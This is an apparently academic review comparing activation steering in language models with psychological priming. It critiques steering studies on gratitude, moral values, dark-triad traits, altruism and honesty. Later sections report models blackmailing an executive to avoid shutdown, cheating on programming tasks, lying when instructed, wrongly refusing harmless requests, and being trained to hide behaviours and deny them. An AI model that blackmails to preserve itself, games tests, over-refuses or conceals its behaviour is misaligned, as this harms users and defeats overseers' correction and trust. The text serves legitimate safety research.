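Models' training text also includes published psychology. Peng and colleagues gave people and their twins a well-known organ-donation scenario, in which people are expected to keep whatever donor status they already have. The twins showed a large effect, while the people showed none. When everyone started as a donor, 88 per cent of twins stayed one, against 61 per cent of people. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, the people showed the effect but the twins did not reliably show it. Peng and colleagues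 suggest that the organ-donation study is better represented in the training data. If so, a model given a psychologist's materials may reproduce the published result, much as a participant who has guessed the hypothesis might. A vector has an advantage here because it adds no recognizable instruction to the prompt, although the questions that follow may still reveal the study's purpose.

### Choices and unreported runs

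Flexible analysis affects steering research in much the same way as priming research, but quick sampling makes the problem worse. Researchers choose the contrastive pairs, the layer, the strength, the token positions and the scoring method, and most of these choices have several defensible options. A steering researcher can try a hundred versions overnight and report the best, whereas a priming researcher had to recruit more students to try another version.

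*Look Before You Steer* (2026) observes that existing work with sparse autoencoder features largely selects and tunes them retrospectively. This is reasonable for building a tool, but the best result from many attempts overstates what a typical attempt would achieve. The paper proposes using the geometry of the autoencoder's directions to predict, before any steering, how hard a feature needs pushing. A researcher could use such a prediction to fix the choice in advance.

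Steering research probably also shares priming research's problem of selective reporting. A steering vector that has no effect looks like unfinished engineering, so the researcher who made it has little reason to write it up.

### Writing about gratitude and injecting it

Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, ran a priming experiment and a steering experiment on the same model. The materials came from one of Peng and colleagues' studies, which drew on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people. A thousand of these people, and their digital twins, had each done a short writing task. In the half about gratitude, they described either a time when they felt sincerely grateful or their morning routine. In the half about control, they described either an event they had no control over or one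 they did. This manipulation is much more open than hiding "Florida" in a scrambled sentence.

Everyone then answered three sets of questions on seven-point scales. The manipulation check measured how grateful, or how much in control, they felt. The proximal measure covered something close to the intended state. For gratitude it was elevation, which includes feeling moved or uplifted, and for control it was mental fatigue while recalling the event. The distal measure covered something further away. For gratitude it was concern for people hurt by tariffs, and for control it was a desire for predictability.

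Fan had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, play 100 of the personas, each from a summary of about 2,000 words. Every persona went through every condition. The table gives the effect of the writing task in the original participants, in their twins (run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1) and in Llama. For the first two measures in each half of the table, positive numbers are in the expected direction.

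| Measure | Humans | Digital twins | Fan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude: manipulation check | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Gratitude: elevation | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gratitude: concern about tariffs | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Lack of control: manipulation check | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Lack of control: fatigue | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Lack of control: desire for predictability | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

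The sizes of the effects differ a good deal, though someone who looked only at their signs, as priming researchers often did, would see close agreement. The twins' loss of a sense of control was three times as large as the humans', and Fan's model fell in between, as it did in five of the six rows. The writing task had no reliable effect on the two distal measures in Fan's model.

For the steering experiment, Fan dropped the writing task and asked the same questions while adding a vector at layers 16 to 18. Each vector was the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of roughly 250 texts from the original human participants, such as the grateful memories and the morning routines. Fan used four strengths, from 1.8 to 3.9, and also asked the questions with neither a writing task nor a vector.

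| Condition | Gratitude | Elevation | Sense of control | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: morning routine, or event in their control | 3.75 | 3.12 | 4.53 | 2.21 |
| Writing: grateful memory, or event out of their control | 4.85 | 3.70 | 3.90 | 2.64 |
| No writing, no vector | 3.85 | 3.51 | 4.25 | 2.65 |
| Vector at 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.14 | 3.59 |
| Vector at 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 2.92 | 3.73 |
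| Vector at 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 2.86 | 4.06 |
| Vector at 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 2.39 | 4.49 |

The gratitude score rises with each increase in strength and passes the writing task's 4.85 at a strength of about 2.7 (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 2.8). The lack-of-control vector overshoots the writing task even at its weakest setting, so no strength in the tested range matches it.

Matching the writing task on the manipulation check does not make the rest of the pattern match. At 2.7, elevation is about 4.8 (interpolated between the rows), more than a point above what the writing task produced. Elevation matches at 1.8, where the gratitude score has hardly moved. Fan concludes that the vector probably amplifies a tendency the twins already have, rather than recreating the state that writing induces.

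The row without writing or a vector matters most for judging other steering studies. Leaving out the writing task raised elevation by 0.39 compared with the morning-routine condition. It also raised fatigue to the level of people writing about an event beyond their control, probably because the questions ask how hard it was to recall and describe an event, and the model had not described one. Nearly two thirds of the rise in elevation under the weak gratitude vector came from the shorter prompt. The vector itself added 0.22 points, which was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Without this row, a researcher could have compared 3.73 with 3.70 and concluded that the vector reproduces the writing task's effect on elevation.

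Pushes in opposite directions both lowered one distal measure, the desire for predictability. A vector pointing towards being in control, at a strength of 2.5, lowered it by 0.55 points compared with no vector, and the strongest push towards lack of control lowered it by 0.46. If the vector affected that desire through a sense of control, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. The reversed gratitude vector made no reliable difference to any measure.

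Fan reports all 39 comparisons between the two methods for each half of the study, with corrected p-values, far more than early priming papers offered. But the study covers only one model and one way of building vectors. Fan chose the strengths after a pilot on three personas who then stayed in the main sample, and ran no equivalence tests. At the highest strength, only 72 per cent of the gratitude runs and 77 per cent of the others gave usable answers. Fan also did not test a random or unrelated vector, so any vector of that size might have caused some of the rise in ratings. Every outcome is a number the model gave when asked what its persona felt or believed, so the study did not measure conduct.

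### From the name to the mechanism

Priming researchers named their manipulations after a concept and then credited that concept with whatever followed. It is easy to do the same with a vector labelled "gratitude". Fan's grateful memories and morning routines differ in much more than feeling. A simple classifier that saw only the words people had used told the two sets apart perfectly, compared with 77 per cent accuracy for the other pair of topics. The vectors also included activations from the writing instructions, which differed between conditions. Fan did this deliberately, because the human task mixes topic and feeling in the same way and the aim was to replace that task. But the resulting direction may encode the topic of other people's kindness, as against brushing one's teeth, at least as much as gratitude.

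Sparse autoencoder features have a related problem. According to *Look Before You Steer*, steering is never perfectly targeted, because pushing one feature also engages others that point in similar directions. When a feature has many such neighbours and they promote the same behaviour, a smaller push is enough to produce a given change. Part of the effect credited to one feature may therefore come from its neighbours. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a gap between how easily people can interpret a feature and how useful it is for steering.

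### The wrong materials

Defenders of priming often blamed a failed replication on its materials or participants. In *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science*, Cesario adds that a good theory could predict how effects vary with such details. Nobody had such a theory when the replications failed, which weakened this defence.

Steering researchers have begun to use the same defence. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes the weak results of earlier work to the choice of features. Some features mainly respond to the input and others mainly affect the output, so a researcher who picks features by the texts that activate them may pick ones that have little effect on the output when used for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen also responded to negative results with a better way of choosing features, and researchers who reported strong effects from steering for honesty credited the quality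 of their dataset.

The defence that the materials were poor is more credible here than in psychology, because people can measure the quality of the materials before they see any steering results. Braun compared 36 datasets of contrastive pairs. Datasets whose pairs gave differences that pointed in similar directions steered better and needed fewer examples to produce a stable vector. A critic who blames bad pairs can therefore calculate this agreement and show that it was low. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that another plausible measure, the distance between positive and negative examples, predicts success poorly. Adding examples shrank that distance but still improved the steering.

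*Genesis Steering* (2026) tested directly whether the choice of examples matters. It ranked candidates by how likely the model was to have seen them in training, built vectors from the top 128, and compared these with vectors from ten random subsets of the same size. On Tülu-3-8B, an open model, the selected examples raised a steerability score by 0.009 to 0.014. For one of the ranking methods, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.001 to 0.029. There was little room for improvement, since every vector for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) already scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Selection could matter more for a behaviour that is hard to steer, but gains this small could not explain why one laboratory finds a strong effect and another finds none.

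Steering also allows a kind of replication that is impossible in psychology. If the original team publishes its vector and the model is open, a second team can use identical materials on an identical subject. If that replication fails, the materials cannot be to blame. They could be to blame if the second team uses a different model, because it then has to build a new vector from new pairs. Anyone who blames the new pairs should say which property of them was wrong and show on fresh prompts that correcting it restores the effect.

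### Priming by words and sentence structure

Text reliably primes language models in the sense that repeating a word makes them more likely to produce it again. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small models on speech addressed to children and preregistered the tests. After "there is a ball and a cup", adding "that is a ball" made the models more likely to complete "this is a" with "ball". This held in 85 to 100 per cent of cases in each of the nine combinations of model size and training time. More repetitions strengthened the effect, which was about half as strong in the largest, longest-trained models as in the smallest, least-trained ones.

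Cacioli also shows how a control can expose a wrong explanation. Children tend to assume that a new word names whichever object has no name yet, and the models seemed to do the same in some tests, preferring a made-up word to a familiar noun. But they favoured made-up words because they had just seen a similar one. They preferred the made-up word in 6.0 of 8 items when the context contained only another made-up word, and in 2.7 of 8 when it contained a familiar object they could rule out.

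Sentence structure primes models too. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven models a sentence such as "the woman gave the book to the man" and then the start of an unrelated one. The models completed the second sentence with the same structure 24 to 31 per cent of the time, against 7 to 10 per cent with no sentence before it. Much of that gap comes from having any sentence about giving first, since the models used the same structure 18 to 22 per cent of the time after "the woman gave the man the book". The remaining difference was significant in every model. These figures rely on an automatic classifier. In a much smaller hand-labelled sample, most differences were in the same direction, but only one of twelve comparisons with the two unprimed conditions was reliable.

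A vector can reproduce part of this effect. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) extracted vectors from prime sentences and added them while Llama models processed new sentences without a prime. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the preferred structure in the right direction for all 22 verbs, but vectors from layer 10 often shifted it the same way whichever structure they came from. Real primes have a larger effect when their structure is unusual for the verb, and the vectors did not reproduce this. As in Fan's experiment, adding a vector was not equivalent to giving the model the text.

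None of this establishes that activating a concept changes conduct. Models learn to predict text, where words and constructions often recur. In Cacioli's training data, a noun such as "ball" reappeared within three sentences more than a third of the time. A model that predicts well should therefore repeat recent words and structures. A claim about honesty also requires evidence that links this repetition to conduct. Semantic priming in people was just as well established, but the inference from it to conduct still failed.

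The step might be easier for a model because a true answer and a false one are both choices of the next token, which the model computes from the same residual stream that the vector alters. The word "wrinkle" has no such direct connection to how a student walks. Sherman and Rivers also object that nobody has explained which responses count as behaviour, since pressing a key is behaviour too. But the step can fail in models as well. Walsh and Barkett's vector changed how a model labelled a gamble without changing how much it bet. In Fan's study, a model can score high on gratitude only by endorsing words like "grateful". The questions about tariffs and predictability come closer to a test that does not name the concept, and on those the writing task had almost no effect and the vectors had no consistent effect.

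## What has been reported for virtues, vices and moral values

Researchers who steer moral traits have measured outcomes ranging from a model's ratings of itself to its play in a long game of deception. Questionnaires are furthest from conduct, because the model only rates how well a statement describes it. Judgements about what someone should do are a little closer, as are stories in which a character behaves well or badly. Choices whose consequences the prompt spells out, such as giving away money, are closer still, and tasks in which the model acts over many steps towards a goal are the closest. An effect on one kind of outcome does not guarantee an effect on the next, as Walsh and Barkett found with gambling.

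### Questionnaire answers

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version trained to follow instructions, making 14 in total. They based the steering vectors on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average over scenarios that merely break a social convention. This is a careful contrast because the subtraction should largely cancel out a general sense that somebody did something wrong.

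They then gave each model a standard questionnaire about the five foundations while adding the vectors at up to 20 per cent of the residual stream's typical size. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. The changes were small. At the strongest steering, the reported slopes work out to about 0.5 points on a five-point scale for the instruction-trained Mistral-7B, 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.03 for the base version of Mistral-7B.

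The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look. Yu and colleagues computed each score from the probabilities of the five possible answers, so the scores have no sampling noise, and a small shift in almost any direction changes the score roughly in proportion. They also searched the layers for the steepest rise on this same questionnaire, so the count of 68 means only that at least one layer passed in each case. A random direction would also raise the score at some layers by chance, so the count is hard to interpret without the same count for matched random vectors.

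A better test kept the layer fixed and changed the questionnaire. The vector ran from authority towards care, and was predicted to raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as conformity on a separate inventory of human values. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of 84 cases, compared with about half expected by chance. But the cases overlap, because two of the six outcomes in each model are summaries that include the other four. The vector was also expected to make the models rate their own politics as more liberal, but it did so in only 4 of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise of a single question and to training that discourages models from stating political views, but the paper still lists political ideology among the things its steering reliably changes.

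Their check on side effects is mostly reassuring. In the 11 models they tested, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points within the main range of strengths. But one of the models scored 26 per cent before steering, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, report a far larger effect size, d = 10.62. They used sparse autoencoder features to steer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct towards the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. To find the features, they had the model respond to 140 items from personality tests, once as a manipulative persona and once as a kind one, and compared the features' activity. They then amplified the three features that differed most, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal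 expectations" and "acting without consequences".

Berg and Lulla's d of 10.62 comes from 12 vignettes that they wrote themselves and call the Behavioral Decision Task. The average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is darker. They divided this rise of 0.77 points by the spread between five runs of the same 12 questions, which was tiny because the model answers almost identically each time. The result shows that the runs agreed with one another, but it is little evidence of how large the change is and no evidence that 12 other vignettes would show it.

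Despite its name, the task measured how the model said it would behave, rather than its actual behaviour. The system prompt presented the task as a personality questionnaire and required a single-digit answer. The established dark-triad questionnaire also relied on self-report, and the model's score on it rose from 2.56 to 3.31. On an empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while self-reported ability to read other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50, a profile similar to that of people high in dark-triad traits.

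The paper's title refers to differences between the vignettes. Steering raised the model's scores for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work, both from 2 to 4. Its scores for letting a colleague take the blame and for concealing a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1, although a prompt could change them. When Berg and Lulla instead prompted the model to be "deeply Machiavellian", its average score over all 12 vignettes reached 4.83, which would have been impossible if either of those two scores had stayed at 1.

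Two answers are weak support for the claim that exploitation and deception run on separate pathways, and other results in the paper count against it. Steering raised the score from 2 to 3.6 for letting a beneficial misunderstanding persist, which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation, although it also deceives someone. Steering also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The paper's main evidence on lying is a game in which the model is given the payoffs of two options and sends a message to a trusting player. The model's answers were identical in every condition, including under the Machiavellian prompt. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs between the two options, the model still sent the same message. Because the message did not depend on the payoffs, the game cannot show whether steering affects strategic lying.

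Berg and Lulla also tried features found by searching the autoencoder's labels for words such as "narcissistic". These raised the score on the established questionnaire to 2.96 but left the vignette score at 1.33. They conclude that such features change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. But both measures are self-reports, so the results show only that a feature can change general self-descriptions without changing answers about particular situations.

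### Judgements and stories

Berg and Lulla also gave the model 20 moral dilemmas in pairs, where causing harm achieves little in one version and a great deal in the other. Without steering, the model endorsed harm in 20 per cent of both kinds. Turning the three features up raised this to 48 per cent where harm achieved little and 50 per cent where it achieved a great deal. Turning them down also raised it, to 40 and 36 per cent, and the features found by label raised it to 46 and 56 per cent. Because endorsement rose whether the three features were turned up or down, the effect looks more like a general disturbance of the model's judgement than a disposition to harm people.

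Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, describe their vectors as moving a Llama 3.1 model from "Vice" to "Virtue". They built the vectors from pairs of sentences written by Gemini 3 Pro. Each pair shares an opening and has one virtuous and one non-virtuous ending, similar in length and structure and built around a word from a dictionary of moral terms. For example, an opening about an animal shelter leads to either compassion and volunteering or apathy and neglect. Hu and colleagues then gave the Llama model neutral openings to continue, and GPT-5 classified each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table shows the percentage GPT-5 classified as virtuous.

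| Foundation | Strength −2 | No steering | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 90 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 |

These shifts are large but less uniform than the paper's text suggests. The virtuous share exceeded 85 per cent for only three foundations, although the text describes all the foundations as exceeding it. For loyalty, the share reached 69 per cent at a strength of 1 and then fell.

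The continuations are also stories. After an opening about an injured bird, the unsteered model wrote that "it was a sign that something was wrong", while the steered model had a little girl gently pick the bird up. The vector made the story kinder, but a writer can invent a kind character without being kind. Hu and colleagues ran no random-vector control. They did ask the model to put each vector into words, but they asked for the most relevant moral keyword or ethical principle, which invited a moral answer whatever the vector contained. The answers did little to confirm the labels, since the authority vector came out as "justice" and the loyalty vector as "respect for autonomy".

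Another experiment in the same paper tests behaviour more directly by measuring which requests the model refuses. A model can do well on this test without mentioning virtue. A probe estimates how strongly the current activations suggest each vice, and when an estimate passes 0.2, the system adds the corresponding virtue vector in proportion to the excess. With steering, attacks designed to extract harmful answers succeeded 19.66 per cent of the time, and the model wrongly refused 2 per cent of harmless requests. Both rates were lower than without steering. For example, the unsteered model would not say where to have a sick dog put down, but the steered model listed the options. The published figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because Hu and colleagues compared thresholds on these same two benchmarks and 0.2 gave the best result on both.

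A single virtue word may also cover several things that need separate vectors. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses replies to people seeking support to build a vector for each of three components of an empathetic reply, and checks how each vector affects all three components.

### Altruism and forgiveness in games

Economic games require a model to name a sum or make a move, so researchers can compare what it does with how it talks. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, answer 50 moral dilemmas under five different instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and they kept the pairs in which the altruistic and self-interested answers clearly differed. They computed the altruism vector as the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer and added it at layer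 20.

In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Without steering it gave $15 on average, and at a steering strength of 3 it gave $55. It also offered more in two other games about dividing money and cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared about once per answer at a strength of 3 and almost never without steering, while "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at −3 and almost never at 3.

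The money exists only in the prompt, so the model loses nothing by being generous. But the size of a gift is a much better measure of behaviour than agreement with a statement about generosity, since the model can give $55 without using any moral words. Of the results for virtues, this one is closest to what people mean when they say that activating altruism makes a model more altruistic.

The vector may have raised the gift by disrupting the decision rather than by making the model more altruistic. A model that picked a number between 0 and 100 at random would give $50 on average, so disruption alone would raise a $15 gift. Strong steering away from altruism did raise offers in the Dictator Game and one other game, as disruption would. The matching change in the model's explanations suggests altruism instead, but its explanations and choices could differ in these experiments. Sun and Zhang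 ran no random-vector control, and they do not say how many steered games each average covers.

Ratings and choices diverged most clearly for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight situations, most of them involving a partner who had behaved badly. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much of its $100 to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. In this test, the partner had previously returned nothing. As the steering strength rose, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as increasingly forgiving, but the model sent less money. At high strengths, its answers described sending a small sum, around $30, as a careful way to rebuild confidence. Choices also became less forgiving in a game about paying to punish someone and in one about choosing a partner. Steering would have been recorded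 as successful in all three games if the study had relied only on GPT-4.1-mini's ratings.

Altruism steering had a milder version of the same problem. In a game where the model owes the other player an apology, the altruism rating tripled as steering strength rose from 0 to 5, but the payment rose by only half.

Sun and Zhang also tested whether the altruism and forgiveness vectors were specific to the model's own choices. They built other vectors for the expectation that people in general will be altruistic or forgiving, and asked the model to predict what the second player would do. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original vectors did. The model therefore seems to represent "I will share" and "others will share" at least partly separately, which would be surprising if the altruism vector only made all text about sharing more likely.

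### Honesty under pressure to lie

A model can lie in what it writes, so a test can observe honest or dishonest conduct directly in the text, provided someone knows the truth. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested honesty this way in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 training scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw during a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts that are identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. A classifier trained on the resulting activations provided an honesty direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest text.

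They compared three ways of steering. The fixed method adds the same vector at every token, as in the standard recipe. The other two methods leave a token alone unless its activation falls on the dishonest side of the boundary. Write p for the activation's position along the honesty direction d, which has length 1, and m for the boundary. When p is below m, the target method moves the activation to a chosen position s well inside the honest range:

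h ← h + (s − p)d

The mirror method moves it across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far away it started:

h ← h + 2α(m − p)d

With the boundary at 0 and α = 4, the strength chosen for Llama-3.3-70B, the mirror method moves a token at −0.1 by 0.8 and a token at −3 by 24. It therefore barely moves tokens near the boundary, whereas the target method moves even those all the way to s.

The table gives Herbster and colleagues' results for Llama-3.3-70B. The honesty score is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 100, of Llama's answers to 112 new scenarios in which the system prompt told it to deflect. When the system prompt asked for the truth instead, the unsteered model scored 93. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie. Among Us is a game in which two impostors try to deceive crewmates, and they steered only the impostors.

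| Method | Honesty score | MASK, honest answers | Among Us, crewmates win | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 49% | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 77.1% | not reported | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 95% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 80% | 78.9% |

The gains on MASK are the best evidence so far that a vector can make a model more honest. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength using scores on their own scenarios, which probably inflates the first column, but they used the same settings on MASK. The improvement was largest for lies about known or supplied facts and smaller for statistics. Steering also increased honesty on MASK in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. Earlier researchers had found that steering reduced dishonesty on this benchmark by about 15 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in this study. Herbster and colleagues attribute the larger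 reduction to better training pairs and a more thorough search for the right layer.

It is less clear what the vector does. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, not the prompt's, the honesty score dropped from 77 to 42 under the target method and from 75 to 38 under the fixed method. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, much of the effect is to make the model less responsive to an order to lie. That would be useful, but it differs from making the model more inclined to tell the truth, and it may not help when nobody has told the model to lie.

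The same team steered for compassion, training on 50 emotionally difficult messages and testing on 40 others. A model prompted to be dismissive scored 25 for compassion. Steering raised this score to between 71 and 78, compared with 81 for a model prompted to be compassionate. A judge model rated the warmth of the replies, so these scores measure wording much more than the honesty results do.

### Deception over many steps

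The Among Us result concerns behaviour over a whole game, in which impostors have to keep up a deception through several rounds of discussion. The most striking figure, a 95 per cent win rate for the crewmates, comes from the target method. The impostors may have lost because they reasoned badly, since with the target method this model scored 16 points lower on MMLU and also did worse on two other tests of general ability. Herbster and colleagues attribute the result to honesty and not to poor play because they say their methods cause no measurable loss of capability, but their own benchmark results contradict that claim.

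The mirror method gives more trustworthy evidence. It lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points, and the crewmates still won 80 per cent of games, up from 49. Their win rate also rose when Herbster and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B. It would be useful to know how often the crewmates win when a random vector reduces the impostors' general ability by the same amount.

The honesty vector was also tested on models that other training had made deceptive. AuditBench consists of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator trying to discover the behaviour succeeded 42 to 44 per cent of the time without steering, and 83 to 91 per cent of the time with the honesty vector as one of its tools. This outcome depends on the models' descriptions of themselves, but those can be checked because the people who trained the models know which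 descriptions are true. With an earlier honesty-steering tool, the success rate was 35 to 39 per cent, slightly worse than without steering.

In the last test, Herbster and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which also made it behave badly on unrelated questions. Its honesty on MASK fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent, and steering with the target method raised it to 79.4 per cent. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent after the training, and steering reduced it only to 24.2 per cent, or 20.8 with the mirror method. Steering therefore more than restored honesty but removed at most about half of the wider misbehaviour, which is roughly what one would expect if the vector affects honesty more than good behaviour in general. They had extracted the vector from the original model, so the honesty direction evidently still worked after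 this amount of further training.

### Asking for virtue in the prompt

Activating a virtue by instruction is much simpler. *Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making* (Schnell, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether such instructions bring a model's actions closer to the values it states. Each of 40 profiles gave Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, a score from 1 to 5 for courage, temperance, justice and wisdom. Under each profile, the model said how far it agreed with 56 values in 11 settings, such as family or work. In a separate prompt for each of the 616 combinations of value and setting, it chose between three actions that expressed the value and three that violated it.

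| Virtue profile | Agrees with the value, acts against it | Disagrees with the value, acts in line with it | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 8.8% | 28.9% |
| Balanced | 17.7% | 11.5% | 29.2% |
| Uneven | 16.6% | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| Low virtue | 2.4% | 61.7% | 64.1% |

A balanced profile did not change the total mismatch, but it reduced the gap in intensity between statement and action by 20.5 per cent. Schnell concludes that virtue prompts change how strongly a model acts on a value but not whether it does. However, the profile also applied when the model stated its values, and "strongly agree" was scored as 6 and "agree" as 4.33 on the six-point scale used for actions. A prompt describing middling virtues could therefore narrow the gap just by making the model state its values less emphatically, without changing what it chose.

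The clearest result came from the low-virtue profiles, where the model disavowed the value and then chose an action that expressed it in 61.7 per cent of cases. The prompt had changed what the model professed much more than what it chose. Schnell suggests that training for good behaviour keeps the model's choices above a minimum standard. However, the study measures consistency, not goodness, since the 56 values include wealth and social power. It also covers only one model choosing between hypothetical actions.

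Prompts can also be much stronger than vectors. Berg and Lulla's Machiavellian prompt raised the score on their vignettes to 4.83, while steering raised it to 2.15. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, changing the closing instruction moved the honesty score by 69 points, and the best vector recovered 53 of them. Steering only partly avoids the objection that a prompted model may just be complying, because Sun and Zhang, Berg and Lulla, and Herbster and colleagues all extracted their vectors or features from text produced using instructions.

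### How close each study came to conduct

The table counts Hu and colleagues' refusals and Schnell's hypothetical actions as single choices.

| Study | Questionnaire | Judgement or story | Single choice | Many steps | Claims resting only on self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | That steering changes moral behaviour, values and politics |
| Berg and Lulla | Yes | Yes | Tried, but the lying game was uninformative | No | That the model becomes more exploitative, aggressive and callous |
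| Hu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Sun and Zhang | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Herbster and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Schnell (prompts only) | Yes | No | Yes | No | That low-virtue profiles make the model reject values |

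## Random and unrelated vectors as controls: the blackmail experiments

Without a random vector to compare with Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, readers cannot tell how much of the change in the model's gifts came from altruism and how much would have come from adding any vector. Several teams have faced the same problem when studying blackmail by a model that is about to be replaced. They steered different models in much the same scenario but used very different controls.

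### The scenario

The scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. The model plays an assistant that can read a company's email. It learns that the company is about to shut it down and that an executive is having an affair. In some runs it threatens to expose the affair to prevent the shutdown, and in others it writes only honest emails. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, the highest rate among five models Anthropic compared.

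Blackmail counts as behaviour and not just wording, but the experiments use only one scenario. Running one prompt a thousand times gives a precise blackmail rate for that prompt but little evidence about the rate for other prompts.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran the best-known steering experiment on this scenario, reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to confirm that the intended feeling was there.

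They then averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is the average over its own stories, m(e), minus the average across all the emotions, M:

v(e) = m(e) − M

The subtraction removes whatever the stories share, such as being short fiction about a character. To remove other influences, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which these varied, enough to account for half of the variance. They deleted those directions from each vector:

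v(e) ← v(e) − Σ (v(e) · uᵢ) uᵢ

Their main findings also held without this step, and they write that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the activation for "terrified" in the later layers.

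In the blackmail scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The "desperate" activation rose while the model reasoned about its options and fell when it returned to ordinary emails. Adding the desperate vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the calm vector lowered it. When the researchers subtracted the calm vector, the model produced lines such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Strengthening the desperate vector also raised the rate of cheating on programming tasks from about 5 to about 70 per cent.

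The desperate and calm results are probably not independent. Sofroniew and colleagues list the words that each vector makes more or less likely, and "desperate" is among those the calm vector suppresses most. Adding the calm vector is therefore partly the same as subtracting the desperate one. Both may also act through pleasantness, a broader dimension that accounts for about a quarter of the variation among all 171 vectors.

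A different experiment in the paper has a better built-in control. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then repeated the choices with an emotion vector added at the words describing half of the activities, and did this for each of 35 emotions. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

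The researchers built all 35 vectors the same way and added them at the same strength, half the typical size of the residual stream. The effects of steering closely tracked how strongly each emotion's activation had correlated with preference in the unsteered model (r = 0.85). Generic disruption cannot easily explain this, because it would have produced similar effects for every vector or effects in no particular order. But this well-controlled result concerns stated preferences between two options, so it does not supply the comparison missing from the blackmail experiments.

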